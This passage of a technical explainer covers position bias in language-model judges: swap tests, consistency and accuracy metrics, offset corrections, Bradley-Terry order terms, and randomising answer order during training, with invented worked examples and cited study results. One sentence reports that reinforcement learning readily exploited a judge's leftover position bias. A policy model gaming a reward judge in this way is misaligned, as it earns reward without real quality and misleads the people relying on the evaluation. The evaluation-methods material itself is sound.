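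The two runs should be separate requests with identical instructions and settings, so that only the order changes. The evaluator then matches the slot chosen in each run to the answer it held. If the judge picks the first slot in one run and the second slot in the other, it has picked the same answer both times. If the judge has to name a winner, each pair has four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented.

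| Outcome | Verdict with the preferred answer first | Verdict with the preferred answer second | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | Right | Right | 560 |
| Wrong twice | Wrong | Wrong | 140 |
| First answer chosen twice | Right | Wrong | 240 |
| Second answer chosen twice | Wrong | Right | 60 |

Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. Here it is (560 + 140) / 1,000, or 70%.

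Accuracy by slot of the winner is the judge's accuracy calculated separately for each position of the preferred answer. The judge is correct on 560 + 240 = 800 pairs (80%) when the preferred answer comes first and on 560 + 60 = 620 pairs (62%) when it comes second.

The judge favours the first slot in 240 of the 300 inconsistent pairs, or 80%. A judge with no preference for either slot would favour the first in about 50%.

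Consistency alone doesn't show whether the verdicts favor one position. If the 300 inconsistent pairs had split 150 to 150, consistency would still be 70%, but accuracy would be 71% in both orders. They actually split 240 to 60, so the two accuracies differ by (240 − 60) / 1,000, or 18 points. The calculation is the same as for two models tested on the same pairs, so McNemar's test applies. It gives z = 180 / √300 = 10.4, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 15 to 21 points. If there are several pairs per prompt, the evaluator should resample prompts and keep both runs of each pair together.

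*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) counted how often each judge chose whichever answer came first in both orders, and compared the result with the 25% expected from random picking. The judge in the table would pass that check, with 24%, despite its obvious lean, because it is consistent on most pairs and the lean can only show on the rest. Comparing how often a judge picks the first answer both times with how often it picks the second both times avoids this problem.

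If a judge can declare a tie, the test needs an extra rule for when two verdicts count as consistent. *Language Model Council* (2024) counts them as consistent if they favour the same answer, even when one verdict is "much better" and the other only "better". Under a stricter rule, a win in one order and a tie in the other are inconsistent. Consistency rates are therefore not directly comparable between judges that can declare ties and judges that can't.

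When a model reads more than two answers at once, there are too many orders to try them all. Four answers can be arranged in 24 orders, but rotating the list so that each answer appears once in each position takes only four runs.

### Three accuracies from the same verdicts

Once every pair has two verdicts, the evaluator has to decide how to count the inconsistent pairs. The choice matters a lot:

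| Rule for inconsistent pairs | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 560 / 1,000 | 56% |
| Count them as half right | (560 + 150) / 1,000 | 71% |
| Drop them | 560 / 700 | 80% |

The half-right rule gives 71%, the average of the accuracies for the two slots (80% and 62%). We'd expect the same accuracy from a single run with the answers in random order. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes the usual practice of labelling an inconsistent pair a tie, which gives the same figure if ties earn half credit.

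Dropping the inconsistent pairs is a confidence filter of the kind described in the previous section, so the 80% accuracy should be reported with its 70% coverage. On each of the 300 dropped pairs, the judge picks a different answer in each order, so it is right in exactly one of the two and its accuracy on these pairs is 50%.

Counting inconsistent pairs as wrong is the strictest rule, but its chance level depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that guesses independently at random in each run is right in both orders on 25% of pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer is never right in both orders. A judge that chooses by some irrelevant feature of the answers picks the same answer in both orders and is right on 50% of pairs.

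| Judge without any skill | Position consistency | Right twice | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin in each run | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses consistently | 100% | 50% | 50% |

So 56% under the strict rule is far better than coin tossing but only a little better than consistent guessing. The half-right rule is the best choice for the headline accuracy because its chance level is 50% for all three judges. The last row also shows why high consistency isn't evidence of good judgment.

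If an evaluator runs each pair only once, the measured accuracy depends on how the test set orders the answers. If the preferred answer comes first in 90% of pairs, the judge in our example will score 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 62% = 78.2%. Flipping every pair would lower this to 63.8%. Many preference datasets store the chosen answer before the rejected one, so a script that keeps that order in the prompt would produce a score of 80%.

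### Separating position bias from randomness

Most language models pick their words partly at random, so a judge may change its verdict even when the order stays the same. A swap test on a single pair can't distinguish this randomness from position bias, so the evaluator also has to repeat the runs in the same order.

Take one pair, and let a be the probability that the judge picks the preferred answer when it comes first, and b the probability when it comes second. If separate runs are independent, the chance that two runs in opposite orders disagree is

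a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) or 2b(1 − b), depending on the order. The average of those is

a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (a − b)², which is zero only if order makes no difference. The same subtraction works for averages over all the pairs in a test set.

Suppose a judge picks the preferred answer 80% of the time on every pair, whichever order the answers appear in. It has no position bias, but its verdicts will differ between the two orders on 32% of pairs, slightly more than for the judge in our example. Its verdicts would also differ on 32% of pairs if it were run twice in the same order, so swapping the order adds nothing to the disagreement rate. If the judge in our example changed only 10% of its verdicts when rerun in the same order, swapping would add 20 points, as much as if order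 alone decided the verdict on a fifth of the pairs.

This comparison also detects position biases that cancel out. A judge might favour the first slot on coding questions and the second on essays, by the same amount. Its accuracy would be the same whichever slot held the better answer, and its inconsistent pairs would split evenly between the slots, but swapping the answers would still change more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. The comparison takes four runs per pair, two in each order, though a few hundred pairs are enough for a rough estimate.

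*Language Model Council* used ten runs in each order, half of them with a slightly reworded prompt. Comparing every run in one order with every run in the other gave 100 comparisons for each pair of answers. Comparing runs within the same order can show how often the verdict changes when the order doesn't, although the rewording adds some disagreement.

Setting the sampling temperature to 0, so that the model always takes its most probable word, removes most of the randomness but can make position bias look worse. If a judge picks the first answer with a probability of 55% in either order, its choice is nearly random, but at temperature 0 it will pick the first answer every time. The swap test should use the same temperature that the judge will use in practice.

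The repeated runs also have to keep the order fixed, which is easy to get wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority. GPT-4o-mini also favoured "A", defined as the answer shown first, on 21 of the 29 pairs. Yagubyan presents this as position bias.

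According to the paper's protocol, the order of the answers was random in each run. If "A" means a slot, a judge that followed the content would pick it about half the time, and the low rate of changed verdicts would indicate very strong position bias. If "A" means one particular answer, the 21 wins may only show that GPT-4o-mini preferred one of the two models' answers.

### How large the effects are in recent judges

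*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest change in score from reordering the answers. The paper introduces Rubric-ARM, a judge that writes a list of criteria before comparing two answers, and tests it against other judges with the answers in the dataset's order, with every pair flipped, and with random flips. On the instruction-following part of PPE, RRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, scored 75.8% in one fixed order, 29.6% in the other and 51.0% with random flips. On IFBench, another instruction-following test, it scored 74.2% and 30.2% in the two fixed orders.

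The share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped can't be smaller than the difference between the two accuracies, so RRM-7B must have changed its verdict on at least 46% of the PPE pairs. Its average accuracy over the two orders is 52.7%, barely better than guessing.

Rubric-ARM's accuracy varied by 1.3 points on average across six tests, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B. Xu, Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers while training Rubric-ARM, and they credit this for much of its stability.

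However, a judge that leans toward one position can still show little variation in this kind of test, because the two fixed orders are the dataset's own order and its reverse, not "winner first" and "winner second". If a dataset puts the winner first in half of its pairs, our example judge scores 71% in both orders despite its lean. RRM-7B's very large swings on PPE and IFBench suggest that the winner is mostly in the same position in those datasets. Rubric-ARM's variation of 1.0 and 1.6 points on these two tests is therefore the best evidence that it has little overall lean.

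The SAGE test, from Feng, Wang and colleagues' *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), needs no human labels because it only checks whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. On a sample of 1,120 answer pairs, swapping the order of the two answers gave inconsistent verdicts for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen-3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 76.2% with Llama3-8B-Instruct.

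The team describes its main measure as a mixture of position bias and randomness, but the figure for Llama3 is too high for randomness alone. Judges in this test could choose either answer or a tie. If order makes no difference, two independent verdicts with three options agree at least a third of the time, so inconsistency can't be expected to exceed 67%. (For a judge that can't declare ties, the limit is 50%.)

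The full test has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, which imitates what a judge sees when it helps train a policy. These are some of the 13 judges' inconsistency rates:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
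| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.7% | 41.3% |

Inconsistency nearly triples on the hard set, and even the best judge gives inconsistent verdicts on a quarter of the pairs. Human annotators had inconsistency rates of 14.5% and 33.2% on a sample of 50 questions. But Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so those rates include disagreement between annotators and don't show how often one person would change their mind.

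More recent models still have this problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, tested eight language models as judges and found that 31.4% of verdicts failed the swap test on average, and 24.4% failed for the most stable judge.

Judges differ in which position they favor, and not all of them favor the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted order-dependent verdicts on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first once. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

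### Order effects when the model scores one answer at a time

Pointwise scoring removes the effect of answer order, but other parts of the prompt also have an order. Many generative scorers read a rubric defining each score from 1 to 5, then choose a score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this is a multiple-choice question, and so is open to position bias.

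A simple swap doesn't work with five options, so one test used ten orders. Five came from starting the list 1 to 5 at each score in turn and wrapping around (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and five came from doing the same with the reversed list. Every score then appears twice in each position. Across the ten orders, a judge that ignores position should pick each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserve.

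The test covered six open-weight models. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B picked each position close to 20% of the time.

The order of the criteria matters too when one prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence and fluency. Moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest change was 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

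These shifts also changed which answer scored highest. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt by their average score over the ten balanced orders, and again by their average over ten runs in the standard order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In best-of-4 selection, the user would have received a different answer on those prompts.

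Some of these changes may not be reversals of a real preference. At temperature 0, ten runs in the standard order nearly always return the same whole number, so several answers may share the top score. Averaging over the ten balanced orders gives finer scores, which breaks these ties. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no lean, yet its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts, which suggests that ties or close scores explain part of the effect. An evaluator who repeats this test should separately count the prompts where the standard order produced a clear winner.

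### Whether inconsistency on close pairs matters

The results from SAGE suggest that order matters most when two answers are about equally good. Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little damage to a ranking, and they tested whether the same is true of inconsistency. They needed texts with known differences in quality, so they used two collections rated by people. CLEAR is a set of school reading texts that teachers compared for ease of understanding, and ASAP 2.0 is a set of student essays graded from 1 to 6. They took 200 texts from each and had six small or mid-sized language models compare them in both orders.

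The table shows three of the judges. Close pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in human rating, and far pairs are the quarter with the largest. The last column is the rank correlation between each judge's final ranking of the texts and the human ranking.

| Judge | Texts | Consistency, all | Close pairs | Far pairs | Inconsistent pairs favouring the first slot | Correlation with human ranking |
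|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | CLEAR | 78% | 72% | 90% | 61% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | CLEAR | 80% | 66% | 96% | 97% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | CLEAR | 22% | 9% | 46% | 100% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | ASAP 2.0 | 79% | 74% | 85% | 21% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ASAP 2.0 | 73% | 62% | 84% | 3% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | ASAP 2.0 | 34% | 19% | 53% | 100% | 0.67 |

All six judges were less consistent on close pairs than on far ones, in both collections. Gemma-3-4B was the extreme case. For most pairs, it picked whichever text came first in both orders, yet its ranking was about as good as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was far more consistent. Because each text takes part in many comparisons, Gemma-3-4B's consistent verdicts were apparently enough to put the texts in roughly the right order.

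The direction of the lean also depends on the task. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it favoured the first slot in 97% of cases on CLEAR and in 3% on ASAP 2.0. Two Ministral judges went from 89% to 2%. A team therefore can't use a swap test on a public benchmark to predict which way a judge will lean on the team's own data.

Brocai and Becker then compared consistency with ranking quality across the 12 combinations of judge and collection. The correlation was 0.897 for consistency on far pairs, 0.559 on all pairs and 0.245 on close pairs. Only the far-pair correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The direction of the lean was barely correlated with ranking quality (0.126).

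Twelve data points are too few for a precise comparison, though. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.559 runs from about zero to nearly 0.9, and the interval around 0.897 starts at about 0.65. The points also aren't independent, because they come from only six judges. The experiment is good evidence that consistency on far pairs is informative, but only weak evidence that overall consistency is uninformative.

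Feng and colleagues found a much closer connection, with a correlation of 0.89 across 13 judges between overall inconsistency and the error rate on questions with known answers. Part of this correlation is built in, because when a pair has a right answer, an inconsistent judge must be wrong in at least one of the two orders. Their judges also ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to Gemini-2.5-Pro, and almost any measure of quality will separate models that far apart. Still, the two results are compatible, because inconsistency lowers accuracy on individual pairs, but much of that loss can disappear when many verdicts are combined into one ranking.

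Brocai and Becker judged every pair in both orders, so a lean towards one slot turned into a tie. Training pipelines often run each pair through the reward model only once, so the same lean can decide the verdict, especially since most of the pairs are close. Feng and colleagues consider the inconsistency on their hard set a serious threat to this kind of use.

Suppose a team uses the judge from the 1,000-pair example to label training data, with one run per pair in random order. About 290 labels will be wrong, 140 on pairs the judge gets wrong in either order and about 150 on pairs where the order decides the verdict. More than half of the wrong labels are therefore on pairs that Brocai and Becker's ranking method would have treated as ties.

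A fixed order can do more harm than a random one. Some training methods, including the one Xu, Liu and colleagues use, reward each new answer according to whether it beats a reference answer from the same policy. If the new answer always came first and the judge chose the first slot on every close pair, all the new answers would win and earn the same reward. The policy would learn nothing about which of them were better. If the judge leaned the other way, they would all lose, with the same result. (Xu, Liu and colleagues run both orders and average the verdicts, one of the corrections discussed in the next section.)

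Brocai and Becker accept that reducing position bias helps a good judge rank texts of similar quality. For a leaderboard that combines many verdicts in both orders, a team should look first at consistency on pairs with a strong human preference. For training or best-of-N selection, it should measure consistency on pairs of answers from its own policy, generated in the format and at the temperature it will use in practice.

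## Correcting for position and other constant offsets

A swap test shows how much the order of the answers affects a pairwise judge's verdicts. If the judge also produces a score, evaluators can use the test's two runs to remove the effect. The correction is a single subtraction, but evaluators sometimes subtract the wrong quantity, which leaves the position bias in place and removes the judge's ability to tell better answers from worse ones.

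### Separating the gap from the offset

Let f(X, Y) be the judge's score for answer X over answer Y when X is shown first. A positive score means the judge picks X. If the judge rates both answers, f is X's rating minus Y's. If it names a winner, f can be the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge picks X.

Suppose A leads B by Δ when order has no effect, and the first slot adds an offset b. Then

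f(A, B) = Δ + b

f(B, A) = −Δ + b

Adding the two scores cancels Δ, and subtracting them cancels b:

b = (f(A, B) + f(B, A)) / 2

Δ = (f(A, B) − f(B, A)) / 2

For example, if the score is 1.4 with A first and 0.6 with B first, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, because both scores are positive. The offset b is (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.0, and A's lead is (1.4 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.4. A negative b would mean that the judge favours the second slot.

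There are three common ways to combine the two runs. The probabilities below treat the scores as log-odds.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | σ(0.4) | A wins, 59.9% |
| Average the probabilities that A wins | (80.2% + 35.4%) / 2 | A wins, 57.8% |
| Count the verdicts | One for each answer | Tie |

Averaging scores and averaging probabilities always pick the same winner. The average probability for A is above 50% exactly when σ(f(A, B)) is larger than σ(f(B, A)). Because σ is increasing, this is equivalent to f(A, B) being larger than f(B, A), which is when Δ is positive. Counting verdicts discards the size of the scores, so it gives a tie whenever the offset is larger than the gap.

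The two averages differ in confidence, and the difference grows with the offset. With a gap of 2 and an offset of 4, averaging the scores gives 88%, while averaging the probabilities gives 56%. If every pair has the same offset, both methods rank the pairs by confidence in the same order, so they produce the same coverage curve. Their calibration still differs, so an evaluator should fit Platt scaling to whichever average the team will use.

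The same idea works for judges that read more than two answers. If each of four answers appears once in every slot, each answer's average score contains the same average slot effect, which cancels when we compare the answers.

If a judge returns only a verdict, without token probabilities, p for each order can be the share of repeated runs where the judge picks the first answer.

### Correcting a single run per pair

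With only one run per pair, an evaluator can't separate Δ from b on any single pair, but can still estimate the average offset if the order was random. The better answer is then equally likely to be in either slot, so the gaps average out to zero and the mean of "first minus second" estimates b. Subtracting this estimate from each score gives the corrected gap. In the example, if the estimate is 1.0, a score of 1.4 with A first becomes 0.4 and a score of 0.6 with B first becomes −0.4, so A wins in both orders.

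The estimate of the offset should come from separate data with similar prompts and answers. In a small test set, the better answers may happen to be in the first slot more often, and the mean margin would partly reflect the judge's ability to recognize better answers.

Running a sample of pairs in both orders estimates the offset much more precisely for the same number of runs. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2. With one run on each of 400 pairs, the standard error is 2 / √400 = 0.1. With both orders on 200 pairs, the gaps cancel within each pair. If the half-sums have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 / √200 = 0.035. Matching that with one run per pair would take 3,200 runs.

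Centring the "preferred minus rejected" scores, that is, subtracting their mean from each one, is a serious mistake. With random order, the position effect raises half of these scores and lowers the other half, so it cancels out in the mean. The mean then reflects the judge's skill, its tendency to score preferred answers higher, and subtracting it removes that skill from the scores.

| Mean taken over pairs in random order | Position effect | Judge's skill |
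|---|---|---|
| First minus second | Remains | Cancels |
| Preferred minus rejected | Cancels | Remains |

The four pairs in the earlier accuracy example had "preferred minus rejected" gaps of 1.6, 0.1, −0.9 and 0, with a mean of 0.2. Subtracting the mean gives 1.4, −0.1, −1.1 and −0.2, and accuracy falls from 62.5% to 25%. In a large test set with symmetrically distributed gaps, subtracting the mean brings any model's accuracy down to about 50%. Like a filter on the signed gap, this calculation needs the human label, so it can't be used on new pairs that haven't been labelled.

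If the data always put the preferred answer first, the two means are equal, and their value includes both the offset and the skill. The evaluator can't separate the offset from the skill using those runs without further assumptions, so at least some pairs have to be run in the other order.

### When an offset can be ignored

Whether an offset matters depends on which scores it affects and how the team uses them. Adding the same constant to every score from a pointwise scorer can't change its rankings.

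An offset can also differ from prompt to prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss compares answers only to the same prompt, so adding 2 to the score of every answer to a coding question leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine these offsets. They don't affect pairwise accuracy or best-of-N selection, but they can make a single score threshold unreliable across prompts.

| Answer | Score without the offset | Score with the offset |
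|---|---|---|
| Good code | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad code | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Good essay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad essay | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A threshold of 0 would accept the good answers and reject the bad ones if there were no offset, but the offset makes bad code score higher than a good essay, so no single threshold can separate them. Subtracting the average score of several answers to the same prompt removes the offset, but also any real difference between prompts. If all the answers to a hard question are bad, the least bad one still scores above average. A team that needs an absolute threshold should check the scores against labelled good and bad answers in each domain.

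A position offset doesn't cancel, because only one answer gets it, but it changes the winner only if it favours the weaker answer and is larger than the gap between the two answers' scores. A judge with an offset of 0.2 may need no correction if its gaps are usually around 3, but the same offset could change many verdicts if most gaps are around 0.1.

### Bradley-Terry models with an order term

The Bradley-Terry model can include the offset directly:

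P(first beats second) = σ(s_first − s_second + b)

In 1977, Davidson and Beaver published a model of paired comparisons that accounts for the order in which items are presented. Fitting the model estimates a score for each item and an offset for the judge. This requires only the judge's verdicts, but each item should appear in several comparisons.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, fit this model with separate scores and a separate offset for each judge. They prove that the offset can be estimated even if every pair appears in only one order, provided the comparisons form suitable loops. Suppose a judge's log-odds of preferring the first response are 1.4 when A comes before B, 1.3 when B comes before C, and 0.3 when C comes before A. When these are added, the differences in quality cancel, leaving 3b = 3.0. The offset b is therefore 1.0, so A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.3.

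In some designs, the offset can't be estimated no matter how many comparisons are collected. For example, if a team always puts new models first and compares them only with older models, it can't distinguish a preference for the first slot from an advantage for the new models. Swapping the order of a single pair makes the two distinguishable in principle, but a reliable estimate requires many swapped pairs.

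Cai and colleagues fit the offset instead of averaging the probabilities from the two orders because the averages don't follow a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A leads B by 1 in log-odds, B leads C by 1, and the offset is 4. After averaging, the log-odds are 0.08 for A over B and for B over C. A Bradley-Terry model would predict 0.16 for A over C, but averaging gives 0.23.

The team collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models, which compared answers in both orders on three benchmarks. The fitted model's order-corrected scores rank the language models that wrote the answers, rather than individual answers. Chatbot Arena had 20 answer-writing models, MT-Bench had 6 and PandaLM had 5. The method is therefore better suited to leaderboards than to a typical reward-model test, where the pairs form no loops.

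To test the correction, Cai and colleagues took five judges that were sensitive to order and showed them the responses in one order for all but 5% of the comparisons. They then added eight artificial judges that responded only to position, and measured how well each method's scores predicted human choices that weren't used in fitting. A simple fit that ignored both order and the judges' identities did much worse with the one-sided data, and worse again with the artificial judges. Adding those judges also worsened the predictions of a version of DIAL without the order term. The full version's predictions stayed stable on all three benchmarks.

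DIAL also uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' scores towards human preferences. This is separate from the correction for position.

*BayesJudge* gives each pair its own preference θ, so items don't have to appear in several comparisons. A prior distribution keeps the estimate of θ finite. Each judge also has a position parameter β. The log-odds for A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B does, so the offset b equals 2β. The method relies on judgments in both orders, because one order per pair isn't enough to separate θ from β. It also models ties and the tendencies of individual human annotators.

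In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, *BayesJudge* estimated β at 0.01 for an unbiased judge and 1.40 for one built to favour the first slot. On SummEval's news summaries, it estimated very different position effects for three real judges. The last two columns convert its estimates.

| Judge | β | Offset b | Chance of picking the first of two equal answers, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 45% |
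| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 24% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1% |

All three judges favour the second slot. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, the first summary would need a lead of 4.7 to have an even chance of winning. Without a position effect, that lead would give it a 99% chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's order-dependent verdicts split 68 to 38 in favour of the second slot, which gives z = 2.9 in McNemar's test. If those pairs are roughly independent, its bias is small but probably real, although *BayesJudge* treats this judge as practically unbiased because the uncertainty range for β includes zero.

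The paper also suggests that combining judges lets opposing position effects cancel. The effects can't cancel with these three judges, because none of them favours the first slot. Adding more judges that favour the same slot makes the combined verdict more stable but no less biased.

A position effect can also be described without the additive model. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) studied paid online workers, some of whom click on the left-hand item without reading either one. Its model, factorBT, assumes that a worker judges the items with some probability and otherwise responds to irrelevant features such as position. The table shows why the choice of model can matter. The two judges favour the first slot by the same amount when the answers are equally good, but by different amounts when A is clearly better.

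| Chance that A wins when it comes first / second | Equal answers | A leads by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive offset of 0.405 | 60% / 40% | 97% / 93% |
| One verdict in five goes to the first slot regardless of content | 60% / 40% | 96% / 76% |

An additive offset has little effect on pairs where humans strongly prefer one response, while a judge that sometimes ignores the content makes mistakes on those pairs too. An evaluator can therefore distinguish the two problems by comparing the judge's results on these pairs in both orders.

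Bugakova and colleagues tested factorBT on 13,856 comparisons of how hard texts are to read, made by 624 workers. It ranked the texts more accurately than four other methods. Its accuracy also held up when the researchers added simulated workers who always chose the first text, even when there were as many simulated workers as real ones. It did less well in a test with search results, where half the simulated workers always chose the left-hand page and the other half always chose Yandex's. CrowdBT, an older model that estimates only how reliable each worker is, looked more stable in that test. These results are for human workers, so they don't show which model fits language-model judges better.

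### Checking whether the offset is constant

Correcting a single run with an average offset works well only if the offset is similar on all pairs. If you run each pair in both orders, the offset can vary between pairs, because taking half the difference between the two margins cancels each pair's own offset.

Subtracting a judge's average offset can make its judgements worse on some tasks if the offset varies between tasks. Suppose positive offsets favour the first response, and a judge has an offset of +1.0 on coding questions and −0.6 on essays, with equal numbers of each. Subtracting the average of 0.2 reduces the coding offset to 0.8 but changes the essay offset to −0.8. If the first of two essays leads by 0.7, the correction changes its score from 0.1 to −0.1, so the judge now picks the wrong essay. This risk is realistic, since GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first slot in Brocai and Becker's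 reading texts and the second in their essays.

Shi and colleagues (2025), cited by both Cai and colleagues and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, found that order sensitivity depends on the judge, the task and the difference in quality between the answers. Even a constant offset changes more verdicts on close pairs. Apart from random variation, an offset of 1 changes the verdict on every pair with a gap below 1 and on none with a gap above 1. A constant offset would therefore produce the lower consistency that Brocai and Becker found on close pairs, so a higher rate of changed verdicts on these pairs doesn't prove that the offset is larger there.

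The half-sums give a direct test:

1. Run a few hundred pairs in both orders and compute (f(A, B) + f(B, A)) / 2 for each pair.
2. Compare the averages between domains, and between pairs with narrow and wide gaps.
3. Repeat some runs in the same order to measure random variation. If the variance of a single score is v, randomness alone gives the half-sums a variance of v / 2. Any excess means that the offset differs between pairs.

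For example, the additive judge in the table above has a half-sum of 0.405 both when the answers are equal and when A leads by 3. The judge that gives one verdict in five to the first slot has a half-sum of 0.405 when the answers are equal, but about 1.03 when A leads by 3.

If the offset differs mainly between domains, the evaluator can estimate a separate offset for each domain. If it depends on the size of the gap between the two responses, a single correction will be too strong for some pairs and too weak for others. Suppose the offset is 1.5 on pairs with a gap below 1 and 0.3 on pairs with a gap above 2, and the evaluator subtracts 0.9 from all of them. This over-corrects the clear pairs by 0.6, which changes their confidence but not their winners. The close pairs keep an offset of 0.6, which can still change which response wins, so the evaluator needs to score those pairs in both orders.

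The offset is also unlikely to be constant when a judge writes ratings on a short scale. If an answer in the second slot already gets 10 out of 10, moving it to the first slot can't raise its rating.

### Randomising order during training

Developers can also reduce a judge's position bias while training it. If the training data always put the preferred answer first, the model can learn to pick the first answer without reading either one. Tang and colleagues avoided this by training their preference model on both orders with equal weight. If r(X, Y) is the probability that the model gives to X when X comes first, training maximises the average of

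½ log r(preferred, rejected) + ½ log(1 − r(rejected, preferred))

Training on both orders discourages an offset. Suppose people prefer A in the first example, where it leads by 0.4. If A always comes first, an offset of 1.0 reduces the loss from 0.51 to 0.22, so training encourages the bias. With both orders, the same offset raises the average loss from 0.51 to 0.63.

Randomising the order didn't remove the bias completely. Tang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning easily exploited the remaining bias when the model judged each pair in only one order. They therefore ran every pair in both orders, in training and in evaluation, and picked the winner by the sign of r(A, B) − r(B, A), which gives the same winner as averaging the scores. A position bias that looks negligible in a test can still matter during training, because the policy gets many chances to find answers that benefit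 from it.

### Whether correction improves agreement with people

Averaging the scores from both orders always makes position consistency 100%, because swapping A and B only changes the sign of the result. High consistency after the correction therefore isn't evidence that the judge has become more accurate.

The judge from the 1,000-pair swap test got 560 of its 700 consistent pairs right. Averaging the scores can't change the winner on those 700 pairs, so any gain in accuracy has to come from the 300 inconsistent ones.

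| Accuracy of the corrected verdicts on the 300 inconsistent pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 60% | 74% |
| 70% | 77% |

Overall accuracy was already 71% when inconsistent pairs got half credit. If the corrected scores are no better than guessing on those pairs, the correction makes the verdicts stable but not more accurate. This is plausible when the answers are nearly equal or the judge can't tell which is better. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy on the inconsistent pairs separately.

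The fairest baseline for averaging over both orders is averaging two runs in the same order, because averaging any two runs reduces random noise. If averaging over both orders improves accuracy more, the extra gain comes from removing the position effect.

The best evidence on correcting for position comes from judges that score one answer at a time by choosing from a list of rubric options. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested six judges on two datasets with human ratings, comparing ten runs with the options in different orders against ten runs in the standard order. Varying the order significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of the 12 judge-dataset pairs and significantly worsened it in none. On SummEval, the correlation rose by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B but only 0.018 for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias. The gains were generally largest for judges with strong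 position biases.

Averaging over different orders at temperature 0 produces finer scores, and some of the improvement may have come from this rather than from less bias. The study found this kind of benefit for one judge, Qwen3.5-9B. At higher temperatures, its correlation with human ratings on one dataset rose from 0.22 to 0.31, although its position bias didn't fall.

The evidence for pairwise judges is less direct. DIAL's order term improved predictions of human choices when nearly all the comparisons used one order, but that test was designed to make position effects harmful. In *BayesJudge*, removing the position parameter lowered the probability the model gave to held-out SummEval judgments by about 12% per pair. These judgments include the language model's verdicts in both orders, which depend on position, so the result doesn't show that the parameter improves agreement with people.

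*BayesJudge* also predicted individual human choices on MT-Bench with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best alternative method. The test covered about 61 pairs with two human labels each, so the percentages correspond to 87 and 82 correct predictions out of 122. That difference is too small to be convincing, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting for position.

### The cost of a second run

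Running every pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons the judge has to make. This is usually worthwhile in an evaluation, where the number of pairs is fixed, but it can take a lot of extra compute in reinforcement learning, where the judge may have to compare millions of answers.

A method that needs fewer runs is to score each pair once in random order, subtract the estimated offset, and run a pair again in the opposite order only if its corrected score is close to zero. If 300 of 1,000 pairs need a second run, this takes 1,300 runs instead of 2,000. To choose the cut-off, the evaluator can run a sample of pairs in both orders and check how often the second run changes the winner for pairs with corrected scores farther from zero than the cut-off.

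Using a few different orders of the rubric options works nearly as well as using many. In tests by Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%. Ten runs in the same order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as a carefully balanced set, so a team can just shuffle the options.

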